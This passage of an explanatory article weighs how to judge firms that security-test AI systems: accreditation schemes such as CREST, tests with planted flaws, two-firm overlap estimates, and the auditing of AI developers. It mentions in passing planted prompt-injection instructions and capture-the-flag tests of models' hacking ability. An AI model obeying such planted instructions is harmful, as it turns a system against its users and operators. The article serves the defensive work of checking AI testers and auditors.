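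### What accreditation proves

The main criticism of accreditation is that it measures paperwork and process more than the ability to find flaws. CREST's reliance on documents and the poor reports from CHECK firms support this criticism. The isolation failures at Irregular also suggest it is right, because an assessor who read only the intended design would probably have approved it.

Benson replies that a firm can offer to test AI systems without being able to do it well, and that the new accreditation addresses that ability. According to Tarre, CREST assesses the competence of a firm's practitioners and the evidence behind its conclusions, among other things, so it does look beyond general policies. Defenders can also argue that poor process causes missed flaws. A firm with no method for testing document search is unlikely to find the bank's leak, however talented its staff.

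Reviewing a firm's documents can reveal that it has no relevant method or has never thought about client data, but it is a poor way to tell a competent firm from an excellent one. If half of all firms are good, and an accreditor passes 90% of the good ones and 50% of the weak ones, about 64% of accredited firms are good. A bank that picked an accredited firm at random would then get a weak one about 36% of the time, compared with 50% if it picked from all firms. The real pass rates don't appear to be public.

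Accreditation can also do harm if buyers stop evaluating a firm once they see that it is accredited. The bank's managers may find it easier to defend hiring an accredited firm than a better one without accreditation, especially if the test turns out to have missed something. This gives firms a reason to spend money on the application instead of on their testers. CREST's requirement for evidence behind each conclusion should help, if its assessors examine real reports closely.

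### Testing the testers with planted flaws

The direct way to measure a firm's ability is to give it a system with known flaws and count how many it finds. None of the schemes described here clearly does this for firms that test AI. CREST's accreditation for vulnerability assessment, a simpler service than penetration testing, comes closest because it includes a technical assessment of the firm's capability. It's unclear whether this assessment uses planted flaws, or whether applicants for the AI accreditation face anything similar. AI developers already use capture-the-flag challenges to test their own models' hacking ability this way, so models may be tested more directly than firms are.

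A fair test would need many flaws. If a firm finds seven out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If it finds 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%. The test should also include different kinds of flaws, such as excessive permissions that can be exploited every time and planted instructions that succeed only 2% of the time. The rarely successful ones would show whether testers repeat their attacks. The accreditor would have to change the system regularly, or firms would learn the answers from one another.

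Another method is to have two firms test the same system without sharing results. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six appear in both reports. The first firm found six of the second's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of the flaws. That gives an estimated total of 12 / 0.6, or 20 flaws. The firms found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the firms' successes are independent, but in practice both will tend to find the easy flaws, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

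Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which several examine the same sample and compare results. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* includes requirements for the organisations that run these tests. An accreditor for AI testers could give all its applicants the same system to test and split the cost among them. Meta's two reviews of WhatsApp's message summaries are a less useful comparison, because the firms spent different amounts of time on the work and Meta was repairing the system along the way.

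The bank could check a firm cheaply by planting one or two flaws in a separate test copy of its assistant without telling the testers. A firm that found them might still miss others, but if it missed an obvious one, the bank would have good reason to distrust a clean report.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

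An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists, has a budget and follows its procedures, and still not learn whether a model's safeguards work. Auditors who want technical tests may turn to the same few laboratories that developers already use. Irregular, one of those laboratories, was serving four of the six companies when its isolation failed.

The European Union asks for testing more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. Exceptions include developers that search early and can't find a suitable evaluator, which could plausibly happen because there are so few specialist laboratories. These duties apply to the model vendor, so they don't oblige anyone to test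 what the bank's assistant can do with account records.

### Who checks the auditors

In each of these arrangements, somebody has to decide whether the auditors are competent and independent. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, it can favour one that asks easy questions. CREST has a milder form of this problem, since its members pay application and annual fees. CREST acknowledges in its impartiality policy that an accreditation body's source of revenue can threaten its impartiality. As a safeguard, it doesn't accredit firms whose management systems it helped design in the previous two years, and its senior managers check for conflicts of interest every quarter.

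Those managers work for CREST, so the check is still internal. The same policy tells staff and exam assessors not to criticise CREST publicly. Many employers have such a rule, but the assessors, whom CREST recruits from member companies, are among the people most likely to notice if an exam has become too easy.

NCSC is more independent of the firms it checks because they don't elect its leaders. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS review one another's work through international agreements. Financial auditing has gone further. After accounting scandals, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies and review samples of their audits. A similar inspector for AI auditors could repeat some of their tests and plant flaws for them to find. Until one exists, developers could at least publish who their auditor is, what it was paid, and which systems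 the auditor asked to examine but couldn't.
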